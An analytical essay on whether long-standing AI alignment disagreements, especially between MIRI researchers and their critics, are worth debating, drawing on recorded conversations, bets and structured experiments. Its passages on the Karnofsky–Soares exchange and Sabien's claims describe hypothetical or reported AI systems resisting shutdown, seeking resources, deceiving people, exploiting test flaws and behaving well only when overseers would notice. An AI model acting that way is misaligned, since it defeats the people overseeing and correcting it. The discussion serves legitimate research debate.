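# Nate Soares on whether long-standing alignment disagreements are worth hashing out

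## The claim, and the case for and against it

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Alignment researchers disagree about basic matters, and some of their disagreements have persisted through years of argument between well-informed people. Nate Soares has long been a leading figure at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that is one of the oldest organisations in the field. In a 2023 post, he argued that rehashing old alignment disagreements rarely changes minds and that the effort would do more good elsewhere. The arguments below for and against his thesis come from other discussions, because neither the post's text nor its comment thread was available.

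Two long-standing disputes matter most here. The first is about how hard alignment is. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares describes a "sharp left turn" on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as humans across a range of domains. In this turn, a system's abilities carry over to new situations much better than its alignment does, and safeguards that held before are likely to break. More optimistic researchers expect the important problems to show up earlier, in weaker systems that developers can still study and fix. The second dispute is about takeoff speed, or how abruptly AI would go from modest to overwhelming effects on the world.

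### What an exchange can achieve

An argument between two researchers may shift one person's view, inform onlookers, or identify where the two disagree. It can do one of these things and fail at the others.

One example is a thread on the forum LessWrong between the alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Joe Collman. *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies* collects Collman's side and many of Shah's answers. They were discussing research on "debate", a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge their answers. Collman feared that this research would produce something that looks sound to many people and then fails catastrophically. Shah objected that the same reasoning would count against alignment work in general, since some dangerous failures will always remain. Shah added that safety work in other fields has mostly lowered risk without much thought about whether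 people would respond by taking more risks. Collman agreed about the other fields but not about AI.

Several rounds later, Shah granted that debate research does look harmful to someone who believes that technical work cannot prevent disaster without huge levels of political coordination. That belief was the crux, meaning that changing it would change a person's mind on the main question. Shah's first comment had, as Shah noted, basically pointed to this belief. Both then agreed to stop. Neither had changed position on the research, though Collman reported understanding Shah's view somewhat better.

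The thread didn't change either disputant's mind. It did locate the disagreement, although this was a modest gain if Shah had more or less guessed at the start where it lay. Soares's thesis, as stated, is about whether disputants change their minds. It doesn't follow from their stubbornness alone that the effort belongs elsewhere. Some onlookers are still choosing what to work on, and a conversation that helps them choose could be worth the effort even if neither speaker is persuaded.

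### Whether the field has tried hard enough

In January 2023 the LessWrong users habryka and Raemon published *Review AI Alignment posts...*, which asked researchers to assess work from 2021 as a trial run for a fuller review process. Shah was not optimistic, predicting that reviewers would mostly return to "the same old cruxes and disagreements" that determine whether a piece of work is worth doing, and would have little to say about its details.

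Another participant accepted this prediction but concluded that if the same disagreements surface everywhere, the field needs a better way to resolve them. This participant thought it would be appropriate for researchers to spend about six months on nothing else, unless they were very confident of being on the right side. Shah replied that they had probably already spent around six months debating such questions, though not with a single person, and that the main bottleneck was finding approaches that would make progress.

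A third participant then made the argument closest to Soares's. People had put fairly substantial effort into these disagreements, which had produced good work and led many readers to update their views, but had not really changed the minds of the people arguing. The participant's example was the MIRI conversations of 2021, a series of online discussions opened by Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky and moderated by Soares. The participant argued that if you have tried something many times without success and are making progress on something else, it is not crazy to do the other thing. This argument is about expected value, and someone can accept it and still think the disagreements are important. The same person allowed that the right amount of work might be 10 to 100 times what the field had done so far.

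The evidence is one person's impression. Nobody in the thread counted changed minds, and someone who has argued a position publicly may be slower than a reader to announce a change. One participant also said that big-picture reviews are of little help in weighing evidence because they typically rehash familiar arguments. If that is typical, the readers who benefit are mostly newcomers.

The advocate of six months' work replied that two experts from very different schools who talk for about a week should expect to fail, so such failures are little evidence about what a much longer and less usual effort would do. The advocate thought the stakes justified extraordinary efforts, and guessed that many researchers give perhaps 5% to 25% to the possibility that people such as Yudkowsky and Soares are largely correct on the central questions. At around 1%, declining to engage would be a principled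 choice, but at 5% to 25% it looks more like a result of frustration with arguments that aren't crisp enough to engage with. These percentages are also impressions, not survey results.

### The trade-off in invented numbers

A toy calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. The percentages and the six months come from the thread, and the other numbers are invented.

Suppose a researcher has 60 months of useful work left. Each month spent on the researcher's current view of alignment is worth one unit if that view is right and nothing if the opposing view is right. If the opposing view is right and the researcher switches to it, each later month is worth one unit. Let *p* be the probability that the opposing view is right, and *q* the chance that six months of focused argument would persuade the researcher in that case. This model generously assumes that argument never persuades anyone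 of a false view, and it ignores the opponent's time.

The expected loss from the six months is then 6(1 − *p*) units, because the lost work would have had value only if the researcher was right all along. The expected gain is 54*pq*, since 54 months remain afterwards. If nine colleagues keep working during the argument and then follow its outcome, the gain rises to 540*pq*. The table gives the chance of persuasion above which the expected gain exceeds the expected loss.

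| Probability of the opposing view (*p*) | Researcher alone | Researcher whom nine colleagues follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | never pays | never pays |
| 5% | never pays | 21% |
| 25% | 33% | 3% |

So the advocate's contrast between 1% and 5% is valid only for someone with influence. A researcher acting alone would need to give the opposing view more than a 10% chance of being right for the debate to be worthwhile, even if persuasion were certain.

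Influential people also tend to have more valuable time. If the researcher's own months are worth ten times a colleague's, spending six of them is no longer worthwhile at 5%, whatever the chance of success. The advocate conceded something like this, saying that the time of Shah or of Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, might be too valuable, and that somewhat less senior people from each side could do the work instead. That would take up less valuable time, but fewer people might follow the result.

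Much then depends on *q*, and the two sides interpret the past differently. Suppose that week-long talks succeed only 2% of the time even in a world where six months of argument usually works. Ten talks in a row would then all fail with a probability of about 82% in that world, compared with 100% in a world where argument never works. Someone who started at even odds between the two worlds should still give the hopeful one about 45%. On these assumptions, the advocate is right that a series of failed short talks is weak evidence. Shah's six months are harder to dismiss, although Shah divided them among many people, and the participants knew of no pair of opponents who had argued with each other for that long.

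One participant cited Aumann's agreement theorem and found it concerning that the field had not agreed. The theorem, which the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976, assumes that two people start with the same prior probabilities and update them by Bayes's rule. If each one's current probability for a claim is common knowledge between them, the two probabilities must be equal. Alignment researchers do not obviously share priors, and they rarely have common knowledge of each other's exact probabilities, so their disagreement need not mean that anyone is reasoning badly. It does suggest that a useful conversation would have to examine where their different starting points come from.

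Both of Shah's own suggestions in the thread are ways of raising *q* without having the same conversation again. The first was to identify the kinds of reasoning people use and investigate when they lead to the truth. For instance, Shah treats analogies as a way to communicate ideas or find hypotheses, and thinks many others treat them as direct evidence. The second was to state arguments more precisely to reach narrower claims that people disagree about, though Shah warned that earlier attempts at this had often gone badly.

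### Whether experiments could settle the matter instead

*Disagreements about Alignment*, an essay that the LessWrong user ojorgensen published in August 2022, argues that researchers should not simply get on with their work and count on evidence to settle these questions eventually. In ordinary science, rival frameworks predict different results, experiments test those predictions, and the framework that predicts badly gradually loses its supporters. Physicists replaced classical mechanics with quantum mechanics at small scales, without a separate programme for building agreement, because classical mechanics could not account for observations such as black-body radiation and the photoelectric effect.

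Alignment may not work like this, because the rival views differ most sharply about AGI, which researchers in 2022 did not have. Developers may also need to get alignment right on their first attempt with such a system. Evidence from weaker systems helps only to the extent that it carries over to AGI, and researchers' views on that can range from thinking that a method that succeeds on a weaker system will also work for AGI to thinking that its success shows nothing about AGI. The essay treats this as perhaps the biggest barrier to agreement, since an optimist could sincerely announce a solution based on experiments that a pessimist considers irrelevant.

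ojorgensen concludes from this that researchers need to work deliberately towards agreement on foundations. They would only need to agree on whether a given programme, if it succeeded, would contribute meaningfully to aligning AGI, not on which programme is most promising. ojorgensen's suggestions include stating each programme's assumptions more clearly and organising attempts to find flaws in them. Some of this would be technical research, and the essay's example is a result by Stuart Armstrong that casts doubt on a key assumption of an approach that sought to have AI systems learn human values. Such research bears on an old disagreement without requiring two people to argue it out again, so Soares's thesis doesn't obviously count against it.

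The essay also lists several drawbacks to hashing out these disagreements. People who investigate foundations are not developing alignment methods. If the field defers too much to a few critics, one critic's poor judgement could rule out a promising approach. And agreement might come much more easily once researchers have a proposed solution to examine before release, in which case arguing years in advance would be partly wasted effort.

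The natural reply is that existing systems may provide the missing evidence. This reply is stronger now than in 2022 because the models available to study are far more capable. Some MIRI supporters already say the evidence supports their side. Duncan Sabien, for example, defends the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares set out MIRI's case. He says its core predictions about AI at current levels of sophistication are coming true, and cites emergent drives, deception, hacking and brittle proxies (stand-ins for the intended goal that stop matching it when conditions change).

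If Sabien is right that models of 2025 and 2026 sometimes deceive people and exploit flaws in their tests, misalignment is harder to dismiss as speculation. It is less clear that this behaviour favours one side over the other. An optimist can accept every example and point out that developers found the behaviour and could train against it, while a pessimist can accept that models usually follow instructions and answer that the real danger begins when a system becomes able to overpower its developers. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a post from late 2023, supports the pessimist's answer by arguing that simulations can't test researchers' theory that they are equivalent to the real situation. Only the real situation can test it, and a failure there leaves no chance to retrain and try again.

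The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore partly supports the reply. Researchers have learned a good deal from it about how misalignment arises in systems that people can still correct. The old disagreement remains over whether those lessons hold for a system that people cannot correct. Further experiments will narrow it only if both sides say beforehand which results would change their minds.

Some people see merit in both positions. In late 2022 Soares and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had a long written exchange about one source of difficulty in alignment, which Karnofsky summarised in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023). LessWrong later curated the summary. In the notice explaining that choice, the writer conceded that people had already spent a long time on long-standing disagreements and that it was fairly reasonable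 not to see much value in doing more, but still found it frightening that so many major disagreements remained. That fear is not evidence that more argument would help, but the writer also recommended the piece because Karnofsky had tried to state Soares's view as Soares would, flagged possible cruxes, and asked what further work might resolve them.

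## What recorded conversations between researchers achieved

Several researchers have published nearly word-for-word records of their arguments with each other. The records cover a few people in detail but have no comparison group, so nobody knows what those people would have come to believe if they had spent the time reading or working instead. The records can still show where an argument stopped making progress.

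The oldest long exchange dates from 2008, when Yudkowsky shared a blog with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought a small team might build an AI that improved itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across many groups, which would leave no single project far ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and some later rounds.

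After several weeks, Yudkowsky and Hanson were still disputing what each believed. Yudkowsky complained that one of Hanson's summaries of his views did not represent them "even poorly". He then listed his positions without defending them, because he thought they could discuss justifications only once the positions were clear. In 2012 he wrote that Hanson treated the industrial and farming revolutions as the one true analogy for AI, and that he had never been able to persuade him otherwise. Hanson replied in 2013 that this didn't characterise his position well, because he used past revolutions only as a weak guide.

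A live debate in 2011 had some effect on its audience. Beforehand, 45 people sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, and many more people were undecided. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists another round in 2017, about the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. In 2021 Yudkowsky was still citing new evidence against Hanson, saying that the language model GPT-3 had a simpler design and more general abilities than even he had argued for.

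### The 2021 conversations

Yudkowsky made that remark in the MIRI conversations of 2021, which MIRI published as almost unedited chat logs. Most of the conversations took place between September and November. The main pairings were Yudkowsky with Ngo, with Christiano and with Shah. Other participants included Karnofsky, the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Soares, the moderator, and Ngo both wrote running summaries of the opening conversation.

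Ngo and Yudkowsky found a crux in sixteen minutes. Ngo suggested that AI systems might make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky answered that this would mean operating AI in extremely dangerous regimes, because the system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo thought a system trained mainly to predict or to answer questions could become very good at science without acquiring goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky compared this to hoping for a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because both abilities draw on the same underlying patterns.

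Ngo then proposed that they look at what doing science and taking over the world have in common. Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining that to anyone, and that some things were beyond his ability to explain. So they knew where they disagreed within about the first half hour, but Yudkowsky could not put the reason for his view into words.

Soares tried to help by comparing a plan that reliably reaches a distant goal to a laser that refocuses in fog and redirects itself when it meets a mirror. Humans who try to shut the AI down are obstacles to the plan in the same way, and it would be strange for the plan to correct for every disturbance except those. The analogy is clearer than much of the surrounding discussion in the logs, which suggests that a moderator who shares one side's view can help explain it to the other.

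Yudkowsky later identified another problem. He had arrived with guesses about Ngo's sticking point, and while pursuing those guesses he often seemed to dodge Ngo's questions. He also asked readers not to report any one argument as his main one, because what he argues depends on what the other person finds hard to accept. This is a sensible way to teach, but it makes his position hard to refute, because someone who answers one argument can't tell how much of the case depended on it.

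The last log, between Shah and Yudkowsky, led into an open question session. After the series, Ngo concluded that further debate with Yudkowsky would probably run into the same underlying differences, in particular over how far to trust very abstract theories. He thought it would be more productive to try to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview deeply enough to rederive its conclusions. Ngo had not changed his mind about alignment, but his view on further debate was now close to what Soares would argue in 2023.

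### From an argument to a bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff speed. Christiano expected the impact of AI to grow fairly steadily as developers scaled up existing methods, while Yudkowsky expected a surprising discovery and then very rapid progress. In November 2021 Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a system that had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. He said that this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. Christiano disagreed. He said his view predicts gradual progress mainly where many people are competing for a lot of money, so even a fourfold improvement in a year was not very surprising on a benchmark with few researchers and almost no economic value.

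Yudkowsky asked what would seriously challenge that view before the arrival of transformative AI was obvious to everyone. Christiano answered that a big commercial application would, if it came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field. Yudkowsky struggled to name a suitable event, and complained that whenever he tried, he was told the present was too unlike the future Christiano had in mind. Christiano said he had "mostly given up" on getting Yudkowsky to use his model and would rather make predictions.

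Christiano and Yudkowsky also had difficulty finding predictions on which they disagreed. They discussed machine translation and self-driving cars, but their forecasts for translation largely matched, since Yudkowsky also expects many things to go in boring ways until quite late. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano described the one clear disagreement that emerged, which was about whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%.

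Yudkowsky won. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A commenter on Christiano's post later reported that Christiano had confirmed the outcome.

Christiano estimated that Yudkowsky's win was worth one bit of credit, because Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. An observer who began at even odds between them as forecasters would therefore move to 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. A Christiano win would have moved the same observer only to about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour, because both men thought that outcome likely. One bit is probably too much, as Christiano accepted when a commenter objected, because neither man had thought very carefully about the question. Even at one bit per win, someone who started at 10 to 1 in Christiano's favour would need seven independent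 results like this one, all going Yudkowsky's way, to pass 10 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour.

Christiano had also said publicly, in advance, how a loss would affect his beliefs. His probability of a hard takeoff might rise from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

Still, the bet was only loosely connected to the dispute. Christiano called it mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and thought it gave little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded areas, since investment in theorem proving had been low. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said that its model used only general-purpose techniques, which arguably fits Christiano's picture of steady scaling better than a win by an ingenious specialised prover would have. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that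 the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved before. After the bet resolved, one commenter admitted to losing track of which models of the world had generated the disagreement.

### Karnofsky and Soares on AI that does research

About a year after the MIRI conversations, Karnofsky and Soares discussed whether an AI can do research that matters without acquiring dangerous goals, the question on which Ngo had found a crux. Soares had read drafts of Karnofsky's writing on AI risk and thought they left out a key difficulty. They probably spent less time on the exchange, which they held on Slack, than on the summary, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, in which Soares broadly endorses Karnofsky's account of his views.

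They agreed at the outset that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful enough to disempower humanity, pursues subgoals that help with almost any goal (such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off), and does not reliably avoid obviously unintended and dangerous actions, such as releasing a bioweapon. This sets a low bar for safety, since the AI doesn't have to share human values in any deep sense. They also agreed that if developers push AIs towards ever more creative feats and reward them largely for results, the AIs will probably learn to pursue these subgoals, and to avoid dangerous actions only where an overseer would catch them.

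Karnofsky thought that other kinds of training might produce a useful researcher without this problem. Soares thought there was a deep tension between usefulness and safety that most people weren't seriously facing. To find out why they disagreed, they examined a case that Karnofsky had chosen because it looked simple and safe.

Soares and Karnofsky discussed a hypothetical language model with about a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-3, which has learned to stand in for a top alignment researcher by predicting text. Its developers then use a tiny amount of reinforcement learning, perhaps ten episodes, to make it act exactly as one researcher, Alice, would. Both men accepted that a fully faithful imitation of Alice should be safe, but they disagreed about whether it would stay faithful once the research went beyond anything in the training data. If the method had at least a 20% chance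 of producing a safe and powerful AI, Karnofsky would think that humanity might get lucky. At 10% or less, he would think that humanity would need big advances, for instance in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Soares expected it to fail. Early in training, the model improves by learning shallow facts about Alice, such as that her favourite colour is blue or that she examines the neurons in a network one after another. At some point these facts are no longer enough, because the model has to predict what Alice does when she has decoded every neuron and must work out how they fit together. It then needs much more general habits, such as reflecting on the goal, seeking greater understanding and removing obstacles. Without these habits, it will wander aimlessly, perhaps decoding the first neuron again. Learning them lets the model do the research, but also teaches it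 to pursue the subgoals that make a powerful AI dangerous.

Soares thinks restraint is harder to learn because ordinary situations rarely test it. Even if Alice secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she would not murder strangers for their money, because that would be a bad way to get paperclips. The model can therefore predict her behaviour well without capturing her real decency. Once the AI is working far from its training data, it will notice and adjust if it is bad at gaining resources, but nothing similar will correct a slight misunderstanding of what Alice would refuse to do.

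Karnofsky disagreed with this on two points. He thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach a model not to do egregiously awful things. He also thought good alignment research might demand less than Soares supposed, and could picture a system that did it very well while being dumb in many other ways and not particularly reflective. He suspected the second point was the more important crux. If research did require dramatic reflection, the AI would end up in situations so unlike its training that he would find it much less plausible that its restraint would last.

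A later reviewer on LessWrong questioned an assumption both men had accepted, that an accurate imitation of a human would be safe. The reviewer argued that it might not be, because plenty of people would abuse unlimited power. People who are trying to find where they disagree have little reason to examine the assumptions they share.

### Where Soares's confidence came from

Karnofsky believed Soares was about 85% confident in this argument. He allowed that someone who had thought about it in far more detail might reasonably be about 70% confident, though he didn't adopt that figure himself.

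When Karnofsky asked where the confidence came from, Soares described an imagined game. In it, Soares proposes a way the AI could misbehave after training. His opponent replies that the training data included a situation that would have penalised that mistake. Soares then proposes a subtler failure, or a shallower lesson the AI could have learned from the same data, and so on. Soares wins if his opponent has to invent exotic and unlikely training data. The opponent wins if Soares has to claim that the AI learned unnatural concepts, or if the failures come so late that the AI could first do something to make the world safe. Soares said his intuitions came from playing both sides in his head many times. He suspected that Karnofsky would find this answer frustrating.

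Chess players can learn a lot by playing against themselves because the rules settle who has won, but Soares's game has no such rules. He conceded that it was tricky to play, since the moves are made up and the players will struggle to agree on who has strained credulity more. Someone who plays both sides also brings the same blind spots to each. The resulting intuitions may still be right, since people often acquire real expertise in ways they can't fully explain, but a listener has only the player's report of the results. Soares also said that people who expect the opposite outcome tend to argue from ignorance instead of producing games that go their way. That is a fair challenge, but it applies to him as well, because a few complete games in writing would have given Karnofsky particular moves to dispute.

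Without them, much depends on how far the listener trusts the speaker's judgement. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky used a coin to show how this trust affects agreement. Suppose one person has evidence favouring heads by 4 to 1 and puts the chance of heads at 80%, and a colleague hears this and answers 25%. If the colleague took the evidence at face value, the colleague must have separate evidence favouring tails by 12 to 1, and the first person should accept 25%. But suppose the colleague distrusts the first person's reasoning and counts the evidence as only 2 to 1. The colleague's separate evidence then favours tails by only 6 to 1, and the first person, who still believes the evidence for heads is 4 to 1, should settle on 40%. Both have calculated correctly, and discussing the coin further won't make them agree.

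Karnofsky was in the colleague's position. He wrote that he broadly didn't trust Soares to have thought about the question as well as Soares believed he had. He also had his own sense of how creative work happens, and he had the impression that several machine learning researchers, including Christiano, had understood Soares's intuition and rejected it. He called this a huge judgement call and said he wouldn't be surprised if they had misunderstood.

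The exchange helped Karnofsky understand an argument he had not understood before, and he found it much more reasonable than the more theoretical ones that had filled a similar place in his thinking. He now saw a plausible way for alignment to be very hard even when the training looked benign. Yet he wasn't sure that his overall estimate of the risk had moved, because the argument was about as good as he had expected the pessimists' case to be. People can understand each other better without changing their estimates, which is a reason not to judge such conversations only by whether people's probabilities change. Soares's overall estimate did not depend much on this argument either. He said that he was pessimistic because there were many separate ways to fail, of which this was one.

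### A test that the two might read differently

Karnofsky proposed an observation that should move Soares towards his view. In this scenario, humanity is still alive and AIs do really useful alignment research. Developers trained these AIs with methods much like those of early 2023, meaning text prediction with some learning from human feedback on top, and at least some of the AIs still seem silly in important ways or show few signs of reflecting on their goals. The research would count as useful if an AI were the top contributor to a paper about as impressive as the weaker entries on Karnofsky's list of well-regarded alignment work. The AI would have to really wrestle with the problem, not use a trick to produce something that resembles research. Karnofsky would update towards Soares if AIs were often lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* and nothing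 comparable appeared in alignment.

This is far closer to the dispute than the olympiad bet was, but it has no neutral judge. Soares was less optimistic about getting a clear signal, because many people have had hope for alignment work that he considers obviously hopeless. Karnofsky also worried that if he found the AI's papers impressive and Soares did not, each would think events had supported his own side, or at least not counted against it.

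The condition about training methods has also become dated. The LessWrong reviewer noted that reinforcement learning may have seemed less important when Karnofsky wrote than it did after the success of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Soares could accept that one of these newer models had written an excellent alignment paper and still say that Karnofsky's test, as stated, had not taken place. The two men could settle the problem of taste by agreeing on a panel of judges, or by both rating papers before learning who or what had written them. Changes in training methods are harder to account for, because nobody can specify in advance how developers will build future systems.

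### Christiano and Alfour, and the conversations that stayed private

In late 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried to repeat the success of the MIRI conversations. Its staff would discuss alignment in writing with people from other organisations for about two hours, with a moderator where possible to help them find cruxes.

In one of these discussions, Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, who spoke for Conjecture's side, spent most of their time finding out what they disagreed about. Alfour expected AI companies to put 1–5% of their investment into alignment, whereas Christiano expected 5–50%. Christiano soon suspected that the gap arose partly because they counted different things as real alignment work. They also cleared up a misunderstanding about Christiano's plan to have one AI evaluate another's proposals. Alfour had wondered how the evaluator would keep up with the AI making the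 proposals, and Christiano explained that both would learn from the same data.

With half an hour left, Alfour said they had reached what felt like a crux. He feared that even well-aligned AI systems, together with their tools and written notes, would form a larger system that developed its own aims, much as human culture has. Christiano thought this problem would arrive slowly enough for aligned AIs to deal with it. He compared it to the invention of writing, saying that people before then would have been right not to worry much about its effects on human values. Neither thought they had enough time left for this question, so they turned to how AI companies would behave and left several other topics unresolved. According to the summary of the discussion, it improved understanding but changed no one's view.

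The case gives some support to the view that such talks fail because they are too short. But Ngo and Yudkowsky found a crux almost immediately and had weeks to pursue it, which is evidence against that explanation.

More successful conversations may have gone unpublished. Conjecture let participants edit their transcripts or veto publication, and most of the people it approached were very interested, but many said their employers would not approve. One discussion with an OpenAI researcher stayed private after OpenAI strongly recommended against publishing it. Conjecture then paused the project. The published cases therefore over-represent people who were free to speak and already had public positions to defend, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade. Yudkowsky or Soares also argued in every exchange from Hanson's to Karnofsky's, so it is hard to distinguish general obstacles to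 agreement from the particular difficulty of arguing with MIRI.

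## Looking for cruxes: the technique and a structured test

Most of the published conversations followed no fixed method. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, developed one called double crux. A double crux is a belief that two people disagree about, where either would change their mind on the main question if persuaded about that belief. LessWrong's entry on the technique gives the example of two people arguing about whether a lake is safe to swim in. They disagree about whether it has crocodiles, and either would switch sides if persuaded on that point, so they can check for crocodiles instead of arguing about safety.

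### How double crux works

Sabien, then a CFAR instructor, wrote a public explanation of the technique. Both people need to believe that the question has a true answer, and to want that answer enough to look for flaws in their own beliefs. They also need to trust each other, because someone who admits what would change their mind is showing an opponent where to attack. The method works best when both have agreed to use it. Someone who tries it alone on an angry opponent can seem to be setting a trap, so Sabien advises first asking what the other person sees that you don't.

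The two people start by choosing a disagreement and making it precise. Some disagreements disappear at this stage. Sabien's example is whether middle school students should wear uniforms, which could mean several different things. Each person then looks for their own cruxes by asking what would change their mind. They are in a much better position to know this than to know their opponent's reasons, though in an ordinary debate people guess at those reasons and attack the guesses. A supporter of uniforms might realise that her support depends on the belief that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes.

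Next they compare lists. If the opponent thinks uniforms have no such effect, but would support them if they did, the two have found a double crux. Before relying on it, each should imagine learning that they were wrong about clothes and check that their view on uniforms would change. If the new claim is still too vague to investigate, they look for a crux for that claim, and repeat this until they reach something they can look up or test. Sabien also recommends writing each claim down so that its wording doesn't change during the conversation.

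Sabien counts finding a double crux as progress even before anyone settles it, because the two people now agree about what the answer depends on. Another CFAR instructor described a real conversation about open borders in which one person turned out to believe that opening them would hardly increase immigration to the United States. The two resolved that point with published statistics and a rough calculation.

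### Why a useful crux must itself be in dispute

Disagreements about AI risk are often about probabilities, and an example with invented numbers shows how a crux works in such cases. Suppose two people both put the risk of catastrophe at 40% if some claim X is true and at 2% if it is false. One gives X a probability of 60%, and the other gives it 5%. The first person's overall estimate is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 2% = 24.8%. The second person's is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%. The gap of 20.9 percentage points comes entirely from their disagreement about X. Once they learn whether X is true, they will agree on either 40% or 2%.

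Now suppose both people give X a probability of 30% but disagree about what it would mean for the risk. The first puts the risk at 60% if X is true and 10% if it is false, which averages 25%. The second puts it at 3% and 1%, which averages 1.6%. The gap is 23.4 points. Learning whether X is true would change the first person's estimate a lot, but it would leave the two 57 points apart if X is true and 9 points apart if it is false. Weighted by the 30% and 70% chances, the expected gap is still 23.4 points.

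This holds generally. Let *p* be the probability that both people give to X. Let *d*₁ be the difference between their risk estimates if X is true, and *d*₀ the difference if X is false. The gap today is |*p* *d*₁ + (1 − *p*) *d*₀|. The expected gap after they learn the answer is *p*|*d*₁| + (1 − *p*)|*d*₀|, which is never smaller than today's gap. It is larger if one person would be more worried than the other if X is true and less worried if X is false.

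So people who agree on how likely X is cannot expect learning whether X happens to bring them closer together, however much they care about it. An unlikely X that would alarm them both could halve the gap if it happened, but the gap would widen slightly in the much more likely case that it didn't. To expect a disagreement to narrow, people need a claim whose probability they dispute and whose implications they see in roughly the same way.

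### Whether beliefs depend on cruxes

One critic argued on LessWrong that double cruxes are rare on topics where reasonable people differ, because most considered beliefs depend on many things. An atheist who stopped seeing the existence of evil as an argument against God would probably stay an atheist for other reasons, and a believer who came to accept the argument might well keep believing. If few people have a single crux, pairs who share one must be even rarer.

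The critic's example from alignment was a money bet on the quality of MIRI's research, which the critic doubted and the other person rated more highly. Losing the bet would have changed the critic's mind substantially, but the other person could have lost and kept a favourable view based on other evidence.

The critic also proposed a test. If giving up belief C would force someone to give up belief B, then B can't be true without C, so that person shouldn't be more confident of B than of C. Someone who is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, but only 60% sure that it would cause a recession, must have reasons besides the recession. The critic offered to bet that more than a quarter of the cruxes people name would fail this test. In the critic's experience, good philosophers exchange their strongest considerations, starting with those most likely to change someone's confidence, and move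 on when a topic stops being productive.

CFAR's instructors had several replies. One agreed that beliefs usually have many supports but said these often share an assumption nobody has noticed. A person might have dozens of reasons to think that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, all of which would be irrelevant on the moon. Someone may accept every fact about the harm from climate change and still see no point in cutting emissions, because they expect only geoengineering to be enough. Another instructor said that "crux" is a convenient label for something that comes in degrees. Sabien defended double crux chiefly as a way to teach better habits in an hour or two, and did not claim that it would outperform philosophers with thousands of hours of practice.

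The moon example is a good reason to look for cruxes, but it can't show how often they exist. In the alignment conversations, Shah and Collman traced their dispute to one belief about political coordination, whereas Soares told Karnofsky that he was pessimistic because there were many separate ways to fail. Soares's view has no single crux, because someone who holds it could lose an argument about any one of those ways and remain almost as worried.

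There is a little numerical evidence beyond the instructors' own impressions. CFAR collected ratings from 124 workshop participants who had tried the technique in pairs for about twenty minutes, with staff available to help. The 49% who said they had found a double crux rated the value of the conversation at 8.08 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.56 among the rest. The gap was larger between people who had easily found an interesting disagreement (8.14) and people who had struggled to find one (7.08), so much of the benefit may have come from having something worth arguing about.

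These figures do not measure whether anyone changed their mind or ended up closer to the truth, and there was no comparison group that had an ordinary conversation instead. One instructor had seen double crux resolve disagreements completely, but mostly between CFAR staff, who knew the technique very well. Those disagreements are a much easier test of the technique than a dispute between rival schools of alignment research.

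### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a harder test. In 2022 it had held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions) tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the participants had not spent enough time on the arguments.

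The Institute therefore ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. In this kind of joint project, opponents try to agree on what evidence would distinguish their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the recruitment of 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The published results use aliases, so the participants had less of a public position to defend than Yudkowsky or Christiano did.

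The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics read Karnofsky's writing on AI, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from organisations including DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. In this project, cruxes were the questions, usually with an answer by 2030, that would do most to change people's forecasts. The organisers weighted the size of each change by its likelihood. Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The participants then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of the four most promising.

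The main forecast was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median, start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median, end | 0.12% | 20% |
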